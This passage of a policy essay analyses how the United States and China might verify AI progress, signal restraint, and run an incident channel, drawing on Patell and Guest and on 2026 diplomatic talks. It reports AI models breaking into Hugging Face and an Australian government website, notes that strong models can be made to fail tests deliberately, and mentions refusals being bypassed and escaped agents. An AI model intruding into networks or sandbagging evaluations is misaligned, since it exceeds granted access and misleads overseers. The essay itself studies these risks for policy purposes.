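**Computing power.** Satellites already reveal many of the largest data centres, so declaring them would give away little. An honest count of their chips would replace rough estimates like the one for Horinger. China would have a particular reason to refuse, because its count would include any chips that companies had smuggled past American export controls.

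Even a good count of computing power could miss a secret project. Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and accounts for 95% of it. The missing 5% is 3.6% of the world total, or more than a third of China's total. Patell and Guest note that ruling out unknown AI systems might require rather invasive nationwide tracking of computing power. Counting computing power would also miss improvements in software.

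A developer can publish its best internal model's scores on agreed tests, and a range for how fast its research is going, without revealing how it trains its models. If companies hold models back for six months and research might be running at one to five times its old speed, the hidden lead is between 6 and 30 months of progress at the old speed. A believable statement that research is at most twice as fast would narrow this to between 6 and 12 months.

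A high test score is fairly convincing, because a model cannot easily fake the solution to a hard problem. But the side that is ahead usually needs to prove weakness to calm its rival, and a low score is harder to believe because a developer can make a strong model fail on purpose or submit a weaker one in its place. An evaluator such as METR could make this deception harder by working inside the company, though Beijing might not trust an American nonprofit, just as Washington might distrust a Chinese evaluator.

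Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust between the U.S. and Chinese governments could be an obstacle (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

AI systems have already entered networks without permission. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, and the company said that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, another of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model accessed anyone's personal records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether it was under attack.

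Suppose China detects such an intrusion and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. A warning from Washington helps more if Washington reports accidents reliably. The table assumes that Washington also sends a warning, falsely claiming an accident, in 30% of deliberate attacks.

| Share of accidents that Washington reports promptly | Chance of an attack if a warning arrives | Chance of an attack if none arrives |
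|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 38% | 58% |

A warning is more reassuring when it comes through a reliable channel, but the other government will also be more alarmed if it hears nothing. This would be dangerous if the American government stayed silent because it did not know about the accident. So an incident channel between governments depends on companies quickly telling their own government when something goes wrong.

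### Can the leader prove that it will not abuse its power?

None of these disclosures would show what the leader intended to do with a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They argue that restraint would serve America's own interest by making a preventive war less likely. During the Cold War, too, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war. Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint is the best option, only that governments should weigh it against the others.

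The analysis adapts Fearon's 1997 model of signalling. An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the United States is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and China does not know whether American leaders are restrained or aggressive. China can attack now or wait.

| Outcome | Restrained American leaders | Aggressive American leaders | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China waits and the United States leaves it alone | 60 | 60 | 50 |
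| China waits and the United States tramples it | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| China attacks first | 10 | 10 | 30 |

China should wait only if it thinks American leaders are at least 60% likely to be restrained, since 0.6 × 50 = 30. If it puts the chance at 40%, it attacks, and the United States gets 10 whether or not its leaders are restrained.

Restrained leaders might try to prove their restraint by accepting a sunk cost, which they bear immediately and cannot recover whatever they do later. Avoiding the attack would be worth up to 50 to them (60 − 10) but up to 90 to aggressive leaders (100 − 10). Aggressive leaders could therefore match any sunk cost that restrained leaders were willing to accept, and China would learn nothing from it. Sunk costs can work in an ordinary crisis because the state that cares most about the dispute will accept the largest cost to show it, but here aggressive leaders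 would accept the largest cost. The same objection applies to costs that the United States would bear in instalments regardless of how it behaved.

Tying hands, by contrast, penalizes the United States only if it breaks its promise. Suppose the penalty is 45. Aggressive leaders would then get 55 from trampling China and 60 from leaving it alone, so they would keep their word. China could safely wait without knowing which kind of leaders it faced.

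It is hard to find a penalty large enough to make a state keep its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other countries usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest think several weak measures together might be enough. In the example, a loss of reputation worth 15, a law that added 10 and assets worth 20 held by foreigners would add up to the 45 needed.

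### Which promises would be expensive to break?

A law could require the president to consult Congress before using force, but it would need careful wording. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A surprise attack with AI-enabled weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. A law that covered only open war would also not be enough, because presidents can limit reports of covert action to a few congressional leaders, in some circumstances indefinitely.

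Congress could tighten those rules, and the Pentagon could open its most secret weapons programmes to more oversight and promise to use the resulting weapons only in response to an attack. These measures might backfire, because a sudden interest in rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest to China that the United States was about to have such weapons.

Assets held abroad would be a more concrete guarantee. The United States could place many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Computing power suits this arrangement better than money because the United States could keep using the chips without ever taking them back, whereas a deposit returned on a fixed date would restrain it only until then.

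An aggressive United States might try to recover the chips by force. It would have to seize them while attacking its rival, before the host could react, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

The power-shift problem makes all these guarantees less reliable, because a promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger and perhaps far richer. If AI raised the value of trampling China from 100 to 300, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 240, rather than 40, to deter the United States. A deposit that seems enormous today might then be trivial. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy, or could consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

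The type-shift problem is that American leaders may change, or change their minds. Suppose China is 90% sure that today's leaders are restrained, but expects a 20% chance each year that restrained leaders will give way to aggressive ones and no chance of the reverse. Its confidence falls to 72% after one year and 58% after two, which is just low enough for it to attack. Regular diplomacy would help, even though aggressive leaders can say the same things as restrained ones, because each meeting gives China fresh evidence of what American leaders currently want. Appointing officials with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty might also help a little.

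### Could the leader give up the option altogether?

A state could reassure its rivals without promising anything if it were unable to trample them. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could ensure that its AI systems lacked the necessary abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities no matter who asked.

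Developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want an AI system to behave. The United States could have developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty in these documents. This would be a modest signal of American intentions but hardly a guarantee, since users still find ways to make models do what developers have tried to prevent. Someone with access to a model's weights can also cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests.

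A rival would need to confirm that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no others existed. It would also have to worry about what those systems had helped to invent. An AI that refused to attack anyone might still make a scientific discovery that human engineers could turn into a weapon. Blocking all such discoveries would mean giving up much of the good that AI could do.

The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of AI. A system asked to help build its successor would have to refuse unless the successor carried the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to ensure this, and it might be unwise to try. Safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI's goals, but this guarantee would require goals that nobody could change, so any mistake in them might be permanent.

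Special hardware could limit what an AI system can do, but its designers think it might take several years to develop. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but these restrain individuals rather than the government that owns the weapons. A more drastic idea is a mechanism that would lock or destroy important American assets if it detected an American first strike. A government would have to trust the detector completely before accepting this. Patell and Guest admit that their more speculative ideas are far outside normal national security policy.

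### Why can doubt make reassurance easier?

So far we have assumed that China is certain the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In reality, China might doubt that AI can provide one, that the United States will get it, or that American leaders would use it to trample China. Each of these doubts would reduce China's need for reassurance.

With the payoffs above, China should attack only if:

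chance that the United States gains the advantage × chance that it would use it to trample China > 40%

When China is sure of the advantage, it has to be at least 60% confident in American restraint to stay at peace. If it thinks the advantage is only 60% likely, it needs about 33% confidence, because a 60% chance of the advantage times a 67% chance of American aggression still gives a risk of roughly 40%. The 40% confidence that led to war in the earlier example is now enough for peace. If China thinks the advantage is only 35% likely, it should not attack even if it is certain that American leaders are aggressive.

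This is the strongest part of the case for restraint, because it means imperfect promises could still prevent a war. They might not need to last forever either. If China expected to catch up within five years, it would need to trust the United States only until then.

The argument depends on how bad China thinks trampling would be. If China valued trampling at −450 instead of 0, it should attack once the combined chance passed 4%. But China might also value a preventive war against a nuclear power at much less than 30, and would then tolerate a higher risk of trampling.

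A fast take-off could also remove the doubt suddenly. Evidence of an intelligence explosion in an American laboratory might raise China's estimate of the advantage from 35% to 90% within weeks. China would then need to be about 56% confident in American restraint, with little time to build that confidence. Promises of restraint are therefore most useful if the United States starts making them before they seem urgent. A leader that discloses proof that its systems are very strong also makes its promises harder to rely on.

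China would also have less reason to attack if it gained more from peace. Karl Mueller includes rewards, such as sharing technology, among the ways to discourage preventive attacks. Patell and Guest suggest that diplomats could emphasise what other countries stand to gain from American AI, such as new cures for diseases. If such benefits raised the value to China of being left alone from 50 to 60, it would tolerate a 50% chance of trampling instead of 40%.

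Patell and Guest list two RAND papers, Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, among earlier work on restraint and related ideas. If Mazarr is right that threats of sabotage are not credible, governments have more reason to seek stability another way. The Rideout strategy relies on resilience rather than promises.

Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the United States, but resilience could also calm China. In the example, if better protection for its nuclear forces lowered China's estimate of the chance of a decisive American advantage from 60% to 35%, American promises would no longer matter. A leading state that did not want to dominate its rival might therefore welcome some improvements in the rival's defences, though an American president would find it politically hard to say so.

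### What did Washington and Beijing agree in 2026?

The United States and China began with crisis communication. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two governments would set up an AI safety protocol. He said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

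On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an AI incident alert system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the two countries' first dialogue on AI within their trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

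After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, both governments published summaries of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
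| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text does not limit the talks to systems far better than humans. The difference in wording could still lead the two sides to disagree later about which systems the channel covers.

A larger gap is that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Warnings also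 reassure less when some accidents go unreported. In the earlier example of a channel that carries only half of all accidents, a warning would lower the suspected chance of an attack only from 50% to 38%.

In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency). He also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The expected American agenda included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not mention these topics.

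Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence, but not a precise definition of it. The phrase "minimum guardrails" commits neither side to much until they define it. That day Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

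It is unclear whether the formal exchange planned for November took place. The two governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November, and a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November still described it as planned for that month. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have served as a substitute, but a poor one unless officials also settled how the channel would work.

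Trade disputes could interrupt the talks, because Bessent and He also negotiate on trade. The United States tightened restrictions on AI chip exports shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. In an editorial a week earlier, China Daily had accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting sales of advanced technology to China.

### Which unknowns could the channel reduce?

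The incident channel could help most by reducing uncertainty about a particular event. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese network, a prompt and honest warning could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as the start of a war. Such break-ins have already happened, and the governments could improve the channel without revealing how any model works.

A rival might also learn something about a model's capability from an incident report, such as that the model can break into a well-protected network. But the rival would learn this only after an accident. A company that kept its internal models under control would have nothing to report, however powerful they were. The rival would learn even less from a report about how fast research was moving or what the models could do for an army.

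The dialogue could do a little more than the channel. If officials met regularly, each side would understand the other's intentions somewhat better, and they could negotiate stronger commitments and agree on tests for capability. But the checks on Bessent's agenda apply before a system's release, so they could miss models that stay internal.
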